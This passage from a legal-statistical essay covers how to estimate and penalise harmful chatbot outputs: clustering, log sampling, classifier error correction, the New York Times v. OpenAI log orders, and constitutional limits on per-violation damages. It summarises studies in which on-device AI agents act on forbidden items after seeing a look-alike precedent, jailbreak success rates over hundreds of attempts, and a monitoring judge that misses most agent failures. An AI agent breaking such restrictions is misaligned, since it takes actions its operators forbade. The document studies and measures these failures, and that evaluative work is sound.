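The figures suggest that the signs cluster in a small share of users. OpenAI does not say how many messages a weekly user sends, but suppose the average is 20. If signs of emotional attachment were spread randomly across messages, a rate of 0.03% of messages would mean that about 0.6% of users showed them in a given week, four times the share OpenAI reports. With the reported share, each affected user would send about four such messages a week. If the average were higher than 20, the clustering would be stronger.

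The suicide figures are less suitable for this calculation because they use two definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. A reported 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania could be about 4 to 15 times the share of messages. OpenAI also warns that its system flags some harmless conversations and that some users appear in more than one category, so adding the categories together would count those users more than once.

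*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) says that OpenAI has since published its first report on teen use. A rate for teenagers has yet another denominator, so it would not show whether the 2025 rates for all users had risen or fallen.

### Why unequal risk breaks the formula

Harmful outputs cluster partly because some prompts are much riskier than others. Suppose half of all prompts never produce a harmful answer and the other half produce one 2% of the time, for an average of 1%. If a user repeats one prompt 100 times, the formula with *p* at 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. The real chance is 0% for half the prompts and 87% for the other half, or 43% on average.

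When risks differ between prompts, putting the average risk into the formula overstates the chance of at least one harmful output from a repeated prompt. Repeating a safe prompt adds nothing to that chance, and repeating a risky one soon adds little because a harmful output has probably already appeared. This is an example of Jensen's inequality.

An experiment with AI agents shows how large the error can be. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. A request might be to delete a file or approve a refund. Some items were off limits, such as a file the company had to preserve for legal reasons, and acting on one counted as a violation.

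The researchers ran each model in the table below eight times on each of 24 restricted items. They then estimated the chance of at least one violation in ten requests, both by putting the average violation rate into the formula and by putting in each item's own rate and averaging the results. Finally, they took new items, sent each one ten times in separate sessions, and counted how often at least one violation occurred. They did this twice.

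| Model | Violations per request | Average rate in the formula | Each item's rate in the formula | Measured on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 48% | 99.9% | 80% | 89% and 88% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 98% | 43% | 42% and 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 97% | 43% | 45% and 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 93% | 46% | 50% and 48% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 17% | 85% | 46% | 41% and 38% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 14% | 78% | 29% | 28% and 29% |

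Tian and colleagues point out the gap for Qwen3.5-4B, where the average rate gives an estimated risk of 97% and the measured risk was less than half of that. The other models show the same pattern. Using the average rate overestimates the risk by 11 to 58 points, while using each item's own rate always gives an estimate within 10 points of the measured risk. The clearest case is GLM-4.7-Flash, which broke the rule in a third of single requests, but whose risk rose only to about 40% over ten requests. It must therefore have broken the rule nearly every time on some items and almost never on most of the others.

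The 97% is instead the chance of at least one violation when the cloud model produces one output about each of ten different items chosen at random. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the *k* outputs came from one person pressing the retry button or from ten people with unrelated requests.

Eight runs per item is also a small number. An item with a 5% risk would show no violations in eight runs about two-thirds of the time, and its estimated risk would then be zero. Item-by-item estimates therefore tend to be slightly too low when there are few runs.

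### When one answer changes the next

Outputs can also cluster because an earlier exchange changes the risk of a later one. Tian and colleagues mainly studied this effect in their experiment. Each session had ten items, and the seventh was forbidden. In some sessions, the third item was ordinary. In others, it resembled the forbidden item, but someone with authority had lifted the restriction, so the model was right to act on it.

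Qwen3.5-4B broke the rule on the seventh item in 2 of 192 sessions when the third item was ordinary, and in 58 of 192 when it was the look-alike. Since the sessions were otherwise the same, the look-alike must have caused the difference. The researchers also edited the record of some sessions so that the model appeared to have skipped the look-alike, and most of the affected models then became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The effect appeared in all 13 models tested, though it was only 0.3 percentage points in the least affected one.

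These sessions contained no harmful outputs before the violation, so an investigator who searched only for earlier ones would miss what had raised the risk.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a violation in the first reply predicts violations in later ones. They started 270 conversations from 90 opening messages, each answered by three older models. Another model then played the user for three more exchanges, without being told which rules the researchers were checking. Counting each rule separately gave 1,125 cases. At least one of the next three replies broke the rule in 82.4% of cases where the first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where it had not.

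Even within these two groups, the violations were not independent. After a bad first reply, each later reply broke the rule about 68% of the time. If the three later replies had been independent, about 97% of these conversations would have had at least one later violation, but only 82.4% did. After a clean first reply, the rate rose from 25.6% in the second reply to 31.5% in the fourth. Three independent replies at even the lower rate would have produced at least one violation in about 59% of these conversations, but only 45.9% had one.

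This test can't show that the first violation caused the later ones. Some opening messages may invite flattery, and the later messages may have invited it too because they stayed on the same subject. The researchers also chose messages likely to lead to violations, so ordinary users would see lower rates. But the ratio between the two groups stayed between 1.73 and 1.92 whichever of three judge models labelled the replies.

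The risk per output can also rise as a chat gets longer, as OpenAI has acknowledged about ChatGPT's safeguards. A formula that uses the same *p* for every output doesn't account for this. If long chats are riskier, a developer that tests only short ones will underestimate all three violation rates.

### Comparing published rates

Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that these rates often allow different numbers of attempts at each request (*k*). In one study, a new method had a success rate of 89% against the model Llama 2, based on the best of 392 attempts at each request, while an older method had a rate of 31% with one attempt at each.

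A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore could not show which method was better. The same problem could arise in court if a state quoted the share of prompts that ever produced a harmful answer and the developer quoted the share of individual answers that were harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated part of that study, with 100 harmful prompts and 49 samples per prompt at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, while more prompts had at least some chance of succeeding. Two models with the same rate per output can therefore have different rates per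 prompt and per user.

Jones and colleagues let each query have its own risk. To find the chance of at least one harmful answer, they multiply the chances that each query's answer is harmless and subtract the result from one. The riskiest queries may not appear in a small test, so they estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every query in the test and extend the trend in the ten highest to the much larger number of queries expected after release.

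The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether to release a model, since a simple test of 900 queries might find nothing. It is much too rough for setting a penalty, because an error of a factor of ten in either direction could turn a $10 million bill into $1 million or $100 million. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

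Small tests generally have wide margins of error, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines for rare events. The model in the running example gives a harmful answer once in 5,000 outputs on average. A test of 1,000 random outputs would include no harmful answers about 82% of the time, and the developer could then truthfully report a violation rate of zero.

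### How many independent outputs a sample is worth

Clustering also makes a measured rate less certain than it looks. Suppose an auditor runs each of 100 prompts through a model 50 times and finds 500 harmful answers in the 5,000 outputs, or 10%. If the outputs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points.

Now suppose that all 500 came from 20 of the prompts, each of which produced a harmful answer half of the time, while the other 80 never did. The auditor's sample is effectively 100 prompts, and a different set might easily have included 15 risky ones or 25. To allow for this, the auditor can treat the 100 prompts' individual rates as the data. Their standard deviation is about 20 percentage points. Dividing by 10, the square root of the number of prompts, gives a standard error of about 2 points, which statisticians call a clustered standard error. The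 margin is then about 4 points either way, so the auditor should report a rate between 6% and 14% instead of between 9.2% and 10.8%.

The effective sample size is the number of independent outputs that would give the same margin. A standard formula divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of outputs per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike two outputs from the same prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here *m* is 50 and *ρ* is about 0.44, so the 5,000 outputs give the same margin as about 220 independent ones.

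Running each prompt 500 times instead of 50 would barely reduce the margin of error, which would still be about 3.9 points. Using 5,000 different prompts once each would cut it to 0.8. But an auditor who runs each prompt only once cannot tell risky prompts from safe ones, and so cannot estimate how likely a user who keeps trying is to get a harmful output. A good test needs many prompts to estimate the overall rate, and repeated runs of at least some of them to convert it to a rate per user.

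The same correction applies to the 192 sessions that Tian and colleagues ran with Qwen3.5-4B, which used only 24 different items. The look-alike raised the violation rate by 29 percentage points. Their 95% interval, which allows for clustering, is 14 to 46 points. Treating the sessions as independent would have given an interval of about 23 to 36 points. Comparing the widths of these intervals suggests that the 192 sessions provided about as much information as 30 independent ones.

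Clustering also makes the monthly total in the running example less predictable. If the 10,000 harmful outputs arrive in groups of four, one group for each affected user, the total would typically vary by about 200 either way (still only 2%) instead of 100.

The effect is larger for a small service. The one with 5,000 outputs a month has only 100 users. If each has a 0.25% chance of being affected, about 78% of months will have no harmful outputs, compared with 37% if outputs were independent. At $1,000 per harmful output, the bill would still average $1,000 a month, but the service would owe nothing in most months and an average of about $4,500 in the others.

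## Estimating the number of violations from logs

At ten seconds per output, one person working full time would need about 70 years to read the 50 million outputs in the running example. A regulator therefore has to estimate the number of violations from a sample of the developer's logs, the stored records of what users asked and what the model answered. The estimate can be wrong because the sample happens to contain too many or too few harmful outputs, or because whoever labels the outputs makes mistakes.

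### From a sample to a total

1. Define the harmful category in writing, with borderline examples, before anyone opens the logs.
2. Draw a random sample from all the logs of the period. Sample whatever the law counts, so if it counts users, draw users and read everything each of them received.
3. Have people label each item, ideally two working separately and a third to settle disagreements. A classifier can share the work.
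4. Correct the result for labelling errors.
5. Multiply the corrected rate by the number of outputs, conversations or users in the period.
6. Report an interval along with the estimate.

Suppose people label 10,000 random outputs from the running example, make no mistakes, and find two harmful ones, which is the average result. Multiplying by 5,000 gives the correct total of 10,000. But the 95% interval runs from about 1,200 to 36,000, so at $1,000 per output the penalty could be anywhere from $1.2 million to $36 million. (If the auditor samples whole conversations or users, clustering makes the interval wider still.)

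A sample of this size would contain no harmful outputs about 14% of the time. When a random sample of *n* outputs contains none, the rule of three gives a 95% interval for the true rate of zero to about 3/*n*. The upper limit is 3/*n* because, at that rate, only 5% of samples of that size would contain no harmful outputs. For 10,000 outputs, the upper limit is 0.03%, or 15,000 harmful outputs among 50 million.

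### Why most of a classifier's flags are wrong

A classifier can label all 50 million outputs, which removes sampling error but makes labelling errors matter much more. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful outputs and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags will be correct. A regulator who charged $1,000 per flag would ask for $59 million, instead of $10 million for the 10,000 harmful outputs.

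The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let *s* be the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches (its recall, or sensitivity), and let *f* be the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). If the true rate of harmful outputs is *θ*, the share of all outputs that the classifier flags is:

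*p* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for the true rate gives:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.118%, *f* is 0.1% and *s* is 90%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 0.02%. But *p* and *f* are almost equal, and the numerator is the difference between them, so a small error in the false-alarm rate *f* changes the answer a lot. The table shows what a regulator would conclude from the same 59,000 flags if it assumed slightly different false-alarm rates.

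| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated harmful outputs | Bill at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 21,100 | $21.1 million |
| 0.09% | 15,600 | $15.6 million |
| 0.10% | 10,000 | $10 million |
| 0.11% | 4,400 | $4.4 million |
| 0.12% | Below zero | None |

An error in the recall changes the estimate much less. If the regulator thought the classifier caught 80% of harmful outputs instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to about 11,300.

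To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless outputs. Researchers usually label far fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to count how often reviews of scientific papers made similar points, and measured the judge's false-alarm rate on 94 pairs, three of which it got wrong. Classifiers with false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.01% would both probably make no mistakes on 94 items, so a sample that small is unlikely to distinguish them. The study allowed for this uncertainty in its intervals by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates. A regulator who did the same for a rare harm would get an interval that accounts for the uncertainty but is often too wide to be useful.

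*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by *s* − *f*, which is then small. An alternative it considers, PPI++, starts from the violation rate that people found in a random sample. PPI++ then compares the judge's rate on all the outputs with its rate on that sample, and adjusts the human figure by part of the difference. A useless judge gets almost no weight, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ is safer than the correction, but with the classifier above it would narrow the interval from 10,000 human labels by only about 7%.

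### Reading the flags

An auditor can do without the false-alarm rate by having people read some of the flagged outputs. If they label a random sample of 2,000 of the 59,000 flagged outputs and find that about 305 are harmful, the full set of flagged outputs contains about 9,000 harmful ones, give or take 900. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the logs into groups and samples each group separately. About one flagged output in seven is harmful, compared with one in 5,000 overall, so the auditor learns much more from each label than by sampling from all the logs.

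The auditor must then estimate how many harmful outputs the classifier missed. They can test its recall on outputs already known to be harmful, perhaps from users' complaints, or have people read a random sample of the outputs it did not flag.

| What people label | Estimated range of harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random outputs, two of them harmful | 1,200 to 36,000 |
| 2,000 flags, and 10,000 unflagged outputs with none harmful | 8,100 to 24,900 |
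| 2,000 flags, and 100,000 unflagged outputs with two harmful | 8,200 to 13,500 |
| 2,000 flags, and 200 known harmful outputs, of which the classifier catches 180 | 8,900 to 11,100 |

The last method takes the least work and gives the narrowest range, but it works only if the 200 known outputs resemble the harmful outputs in the logs. Complaints may overrepresent blatant cases, which are easier for the classifier to catch. If the classifier caught only 20% of harmful outputs, the same 9,000 correct flags would imply 45,000 harmful outputs, four times the top of the range.

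*Catching One in Five* (2026) reported recall that low, about 20%, for a model judge that monitored AI agents handling real transactions. In one batch the judge reported no failures. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct that, because with no flags and a false-alarm rate of zero, it gives a violation rate of zero whatever the recall. Only human labels could show how many failures the judge had missed. *Catching One in Five* also cautions that its 20% is recall for patterns of failure, whereas the formula needs recall for single turns. Similarly, a developer that has measured what share of harmful *conversations* its classifier catches can't use that figure to correct a count of outputs.

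The bottom of each range that uses flags is much more reliable than the top. The estimate of at least 8,100 harmful outputs is based on a random sample of flags that people read, so it doesn't depend on recall. A regulator who wants a number that will hold up on appeal could seek a penalty for 8,100 violations and give up the rest.

### How well model judges agree with people

Human labelling is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and check its labels against people's on a small sample. *Chain of Risk* and three other studies from 2026 found fairly good agreement. In *Chain of Risk*, two model judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with each other, though on only 80 examples. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi on whether an answer was safe.

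The agreement rate alone can mislead, because two judges who both call nearly everything harmful will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if the judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human annotators on 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages, and found a kappa of 0.64. Many of the disagreements were about borderline answers. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two experts judge 100 counselling dialogues. The model's labels matched theirs 78% to 87% of the time, and it flagged more than 91% of the replies they considered harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

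A classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A regulator concerned with bad financial advice therefore can't assume that a classifier will detect it reliably just because it detects violent content well.

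None of these figures shows that a judge could count rare violations. Researchers tend to choose samples with many harmful answers, which helps them measure recall but gives little information about false alarms in ordinary traffic. In the running example, a judge that called every output harmless would agree with people 99.98% of the time but find no violations. If a judge instead wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless outputs, it would raise 2.5 million false flags. A judge's error rates may also change from one chatbot to another, so a regulator should measure them on the logs in dispute.

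### When a court will accept a sample

The leading US case on sampling in class actions is *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork-processing plant wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, but Tyson had not recorded that time. An expert timed a sample of workers and calculated averages, such as 21.25 minutes a day for the kill department. The workers' side added the relevant average to each person's timesheet. The jury awarded about $2.9 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award, according to Justia's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016).

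Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) explains that the Court asked whether each worker could have used the same sample to prove her case if she had sued alone. She could have, partly because of a 1946 case, *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*. In that case, according to Coffield Law's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the employer had broken its legal duty to keep time records. Workers could then prove that they had done unpaid work and let the court draw a reasonable inference about how much. The Court did not approve sampling in general. Mollen and Handon (2016), in *Statistical Sampling Evidence Might, or Might Not, Be Admissible in Class Actions*, stress that whether a sample can be used depends on its purpose and on what the claimant has to prove.

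A class of all 1,000,000 users in the running example would probably fail the *Tyson* test. Everyone in the kill department in *Tyson* put on protective gear, so the average was a fair estimate for each of them. The chatbot's average of 0.01 harmful outputs per user isn't a fair estimate for anyone, because 2,500 people received about four each and everyone else received none. If a user sued alone and relied on the sample, her evidence would suggest that she was almost certainly unharmed, so she would need her own chat log to show otherwise.

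A state seeking civil penalties has a better argument for sampling because it needs the total number of violations, not the names of the people affected. A random sample of logs would also provide evidence of the model's actual outputs, whereas California lacked evidence of what was said in the sales conversations in *Johnson & Johnson*. But *Tyson* involved private class claims, so it does not settle whether a state can use sampling to prove the number of violations. The developer will argue that a penalty for "each violation" requires proof of each one. If it lost that argument, it could still dispute how the sampled outputs were labeled and the interval around the estimated total.

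### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

The largest dispute so far over sampling a chatbot's logs is in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the *Times* asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The publishers later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

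OpenAI then offered to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing personal details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). This was the right result for anyone who wants to count violations, because an outsider can check what a company's search missed only by sampling the conversations it left out.

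OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%, according to PPC Land's account of a September 2026 brief. OpenAI has told the court that it keeps tens of billions of conversations. Even at that low rate, 10 billion of them would contain about 12,000 reproductions, with an interval from about 7,700 to 17,900. A sample of 120 million would have reduced the margin of error from about 40% of the estimate to about 16%.

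The definition of the category could change the count more than that. "Verbatim" excludes close paraphrases, and a count of partial copies might be far higher. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports that in the book authors' part of the case, OpenAI put the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations, usually with a few dozen words copied. The period also matters, because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block such copying, and a low rate with the filter in place is weak evidence of the rate before it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter.

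*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training on the publishers' work was fair use, and that he had still not ruled in November. The number of reproductions may matter less than that question.

### When the logs are missing

In July 2026 the publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled the logs. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and deleted or replaced 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’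 sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records OpenAI's earlier argument that the deleted conversations were too few to matter beside the tens of billions it kept. That would be true if the deleted conversations resembled the rest. Suppose that in the running example 10% of the logs are missing, and the remaining 45 million outputs include 9,000 harmful ones. The total would be 10,000 if the missing outputs were harmful at the same rate, but 19,000 if their rate was ten times as high. A higher rate is plausible, since people may be more likely to delete a chat about suicide or a fake nude than one about a recipe.

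A court's options depend on why the logs are missing. A company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, went further and ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved and this harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party. The publishers want an order stating that the logs showed "substantial and systematic" copying. That order would not give a number, so a court counting violations would still need a rate to apply to the missing logs. It could use the rate in the surviving logs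 as a minimum and make the developer prove any lower figure.

Rule 37(e) does not help if a company never kept logs and had no duty to. *Mt. Clemens* might help, but only where a law required records. Otherwise, a regulator can run the same version of the model on realistic prompts, measure how often it gives harmful answers, and multiply that rate by the number of outputs the service produced. This estimates the expected number of harmful outputs, not the actual number. For a service with 50 million outputs a month, the two should be close, provided the test prompts resemble what users asked, which is hard to show without logs. Users' screenshots can establish a minimum for the actual number.

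Sometimes a company other than the model's developer has the logs. According to the publishers, OpenAI said it did not control the logs of its business customers, and Anderson Kill notes that the 20 million conversations exclude those customers' chats, along with temporary and deleted ones. A regulator may have to ask every deployer (each business that offers the model to its own users) for its logs. If it can't get them, it should limit its count to the traffic it has sampled, because a bank's chatbot and a companion app may have very different rates of harm.

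### Reading strangers' conversations

The main objection to mass log review is that it exposes the private conversations of people who have nothing to do with the case. In its December 2025 appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing 20 million conversations was far out of proportion to what the publishers needed. OpenAI's expert later counted only 24 that contained what he was looking for. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because someone who describes her illness, her job and her town may still be recognisable.

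The publishers called the privacy concern a pretext in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs (2025)). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that the publishers and OpenAI had agreed that only the *Times*'s lawyers and experts would see the logs, with identifying details removed. Stein also thought the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the ordinary course of business.

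The replies are good reasons to allow some review, but how many conversations strangers should read depends on how rare the violation is. At OpenAI's rate of 0.00012%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no reproductions about 99% of the time, so the publishers needed millions. For the more common harm in the running example, people could get a usable count by reading 2,000 flagged outputs and 100,000 others, about 0.2% of the total.

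Heavy redaction protects privacy but can also remove evidence. OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result unusable. The publishers say even the second version hid some of their names and web addresses. In a case about false statements or fake nudes, removing names would make it impossible to count the people harmed.

An independent auditor could instead run the classifier and read the samples on the developer's systems, then give the court only the counts and a few examples. But the developer should not control the auditor's access. When the publishers inspected OpenAI's training data on OpenAI's machines, they reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and that the erasure resulted from a change the *Times* had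 requested. A court could avoid such a dispute by appointing the auditor itself and ordering the developer to keep an unaltered copy of the logs until the count is finished.

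## Checking the total against constitutional and statutory limits

Once a regulator has a unit and an estimate of the number of violations, it multiplies that number by the amount per violation to get the total. The total can be unlawful even if both figures are correct. Legislatures usually choose the amount with a single violation in mind, and they often set it above the likely loss to deter wrongdoers and give an injured person a reason to sue. Multiplying the amount by a million also multiplies that extra sum, far beyond what is needed to motivate one lawsuit.

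US courts generally take the questions in this order:

1. How many violations does the statute's wording produce?
2. What amount does the statute allow for each, and did the judge or jury choose sensibly within that range?
3. Does the Constitution allow the total?

A court that can reach a reasonable total at the second step does not need the third. The Constitution therefore matters most when the statute sets a minimum penalty for each violation, as in the running example, where every violation costs $1,000.

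### An overcharge of 66 cents

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Williams* (1919). In 1915 a railway in Arkansas overcharged two sisters 66 cents each. State law let an overcharged passenger recover a penalty of $50 to $300, and each sister won $75 plus costs. The railway argued that the penalty, about 114 times the overcharge, was so far out of proportion to the loss that it violated due process.

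Justice Van Devanter upheld the penalty, writing that a penalty violates due process only if it is so severe that it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". He compared the $75 with the public wrong instead of the sisters' loss, because railways had countless opportunities to overcharge and the state wanted them to charge its fares every time. The case involved only two passengers, so he did not have to consider what would happen if a million sued together.

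### 1,850,440 calls at $500 each

That problem arose under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that play a recorded message. Someone who receives such a call without consenting can recover $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. Each call is plainly a separate violation, and a company can make thousands of calls with a single action. The act is therefore a close precedent for a law that sets a fixed award for each harmful output.

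ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, used recorded calls to try to win back former customers and promoters. Lori Wakefield, who had left in 2013, received five messages in April 2015 and sued on behalf of everyone who had received similar calls. The jury found 1,850,440 unlawful calls, which at $500 each came to $925,220,000. The trial judge refused to reduce the award, reasoning that Congress could set damages at $500 per call and that due process did not require him to examine the total.

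In the Ninth Circuit's *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* (2022), Judge Tallman held that a total can violate due process even when the amount per violation does not. He told the trial judge to reconsider the award using seven factors: the amount each plaintiff would get, the total, how serious and persistent the violations were, how culpable the company was, awards in similar cases, whether the violations were substantive or technical, and the other circumstances of the case. But he warned that a total would fail this test "only very rarely" if the amount per violation was lawful.

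A retroactive waiver from the Federal Communications Commission may help ViSalus. The company had broken a rule that required a particular form of written consent, and the commission excused the company nearly two months after the verdict. The appeals court still counted every call because ViSalus had given up the defence that people had consented, but the company could argue that the violations were technical.

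The trial judge has so far avoided the constitutional question. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, reports that in February 2024 the judge ordered that class members be told about the award and invited to claim. If 15% or fewer did, ViSalus would owe at most about $139 million, which the judge thought was unlikely to raise a constitutional concern. He might then return the unclaimed money to the company. Klotz, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, objects that the judge did not explain why $139 million would be acceptable. The approach also makes the total depend on how many people file claims, which is unrelated to how bad the calls were.

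### Dish's 66 million calls

In *United States v. DISH Network L.L.C.* (2020), the Seventh Circuit considered how to count violations after Dish, a satellite television company, and retailers working for it made about 66 million unlawful sales calls, many to people who had asked not to be called. Dish argued that part of the problem was a single continuing failure to coordinate its do-not-call lists with its retailers' lists. The statute penalises a continuing failure by the day, so at a maximum of $10,000 per violation, Dish would have owed at most $3.65 million a year for that failure.

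Judge Easterbrook rejected the argument that badly coordinated call lists should count as one violation, because the rule forbids calls. A company with badly coordinated lists has not broken the rule if it never calls the wrong person. A developer could expect the same answer if it asked a court to count its harmful outputs as one policy failure under a statute that forbids harmful outputs.

At $10,000 per call, the maximum penalty was $660 billion. Easterbrook did not think a court could judge that total separately from the $10,000, which he considered normal for an intentional wrong. In his view, a defendant whose maximum penalty "reaches the mesosphere only because the number of violations reaches the stratosphere" had its own misconduct to blame. He thought an actual award of $660 billion would be impossible to justify, but a court could overturn it as an abuse of the judge's discretion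 without relying on the Constitution.

The trial judge had awarded $280 million, or about $4 per call. Easterbrook set that award aside too, because she had calculated it as 20% of a year's profits. He told her to start from the harm the calls did and multiply it to account for undetected violations. No court made that calculation. Dish settled for $210 million, about $3.20 per call, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*.

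Easterbrook's reason for multiplying the harm is weaker when a regulator has complete logs. If the regulator has found nearly all 10,000 harmful outputs in the running example, the penalty does not need to make up for undetected violations. A large multiplier is easier to defend if the regulator knows of only 50, through users' complaints.

### Three juries and 24 songs

Shisha's examples of absurd totals in copyright law include the case of Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who shared 24 songs. Three juries considered what she should pay.

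| Jury | Award per song | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First | $9,250 | $222,000 |
| Second | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Third | $62,500 | $1,500,000 |

Everyone agreed there were 24 works, yet the second award was almost nine times the first. The trial judge cut the third award to $54,000, three times the statutory minimum, and held that due process allowed no more.

In the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012), Judge Colloton restored the $222,000 award, which was all the damages the record companies had asked for on appeal. He applied the test from *Williams* and noted that $9,250 per song was near the bottom of the range Congress had set for wilful infringement. Thomas-Rasset wanted him to use the stricter test for punitive damages, which compares an award with the actual harm. He refused because statutory damages exist for cases where the harm is hard to measure.

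The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Thomas-Rasset, calculated that the award was well over 4,000 times the actual damages. Colloton wrote that the total matters as well as the amount per song. Thomas-Rasset had pointed out that $9,250 each for 1,000 songs would be $9.25 million. Colloton answered that a jury might choose a lower amount per song in such a case, and he left open whether the larger total would be constitutional. The EFF therefore overstated the decision when it said the court had held that the Constitution sets no limit on statutory damages for copyright infringement.

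The record companies had some control over the count. Investigators found more than 1,700 music files in her shared folder, but the companies sued over only 24. Claimants who want to protect a high award per violation can likewise sue over only their clearest examples.

### Fines paid to the state

A different test applies when the money goes to the government as punishment. The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines", and the U.S. Supreme Court set out how to recognise one in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it to customs. He was allowed to take the money abroad and meant to repay a lawful debt with it, but the statute required him to forfeit all of it for failing to report it.

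Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that this one was. The maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. Bajakajian was not a smuggler or a tax evader, and if he had succeeded, the government would have lost only the information that the cash had left the country. Thomas also rejected the idea that the harm grew with the amount of cash, because that would mean Bajakajian had done about 30 times as much harm as a drug dealer who failed to report $12,000.

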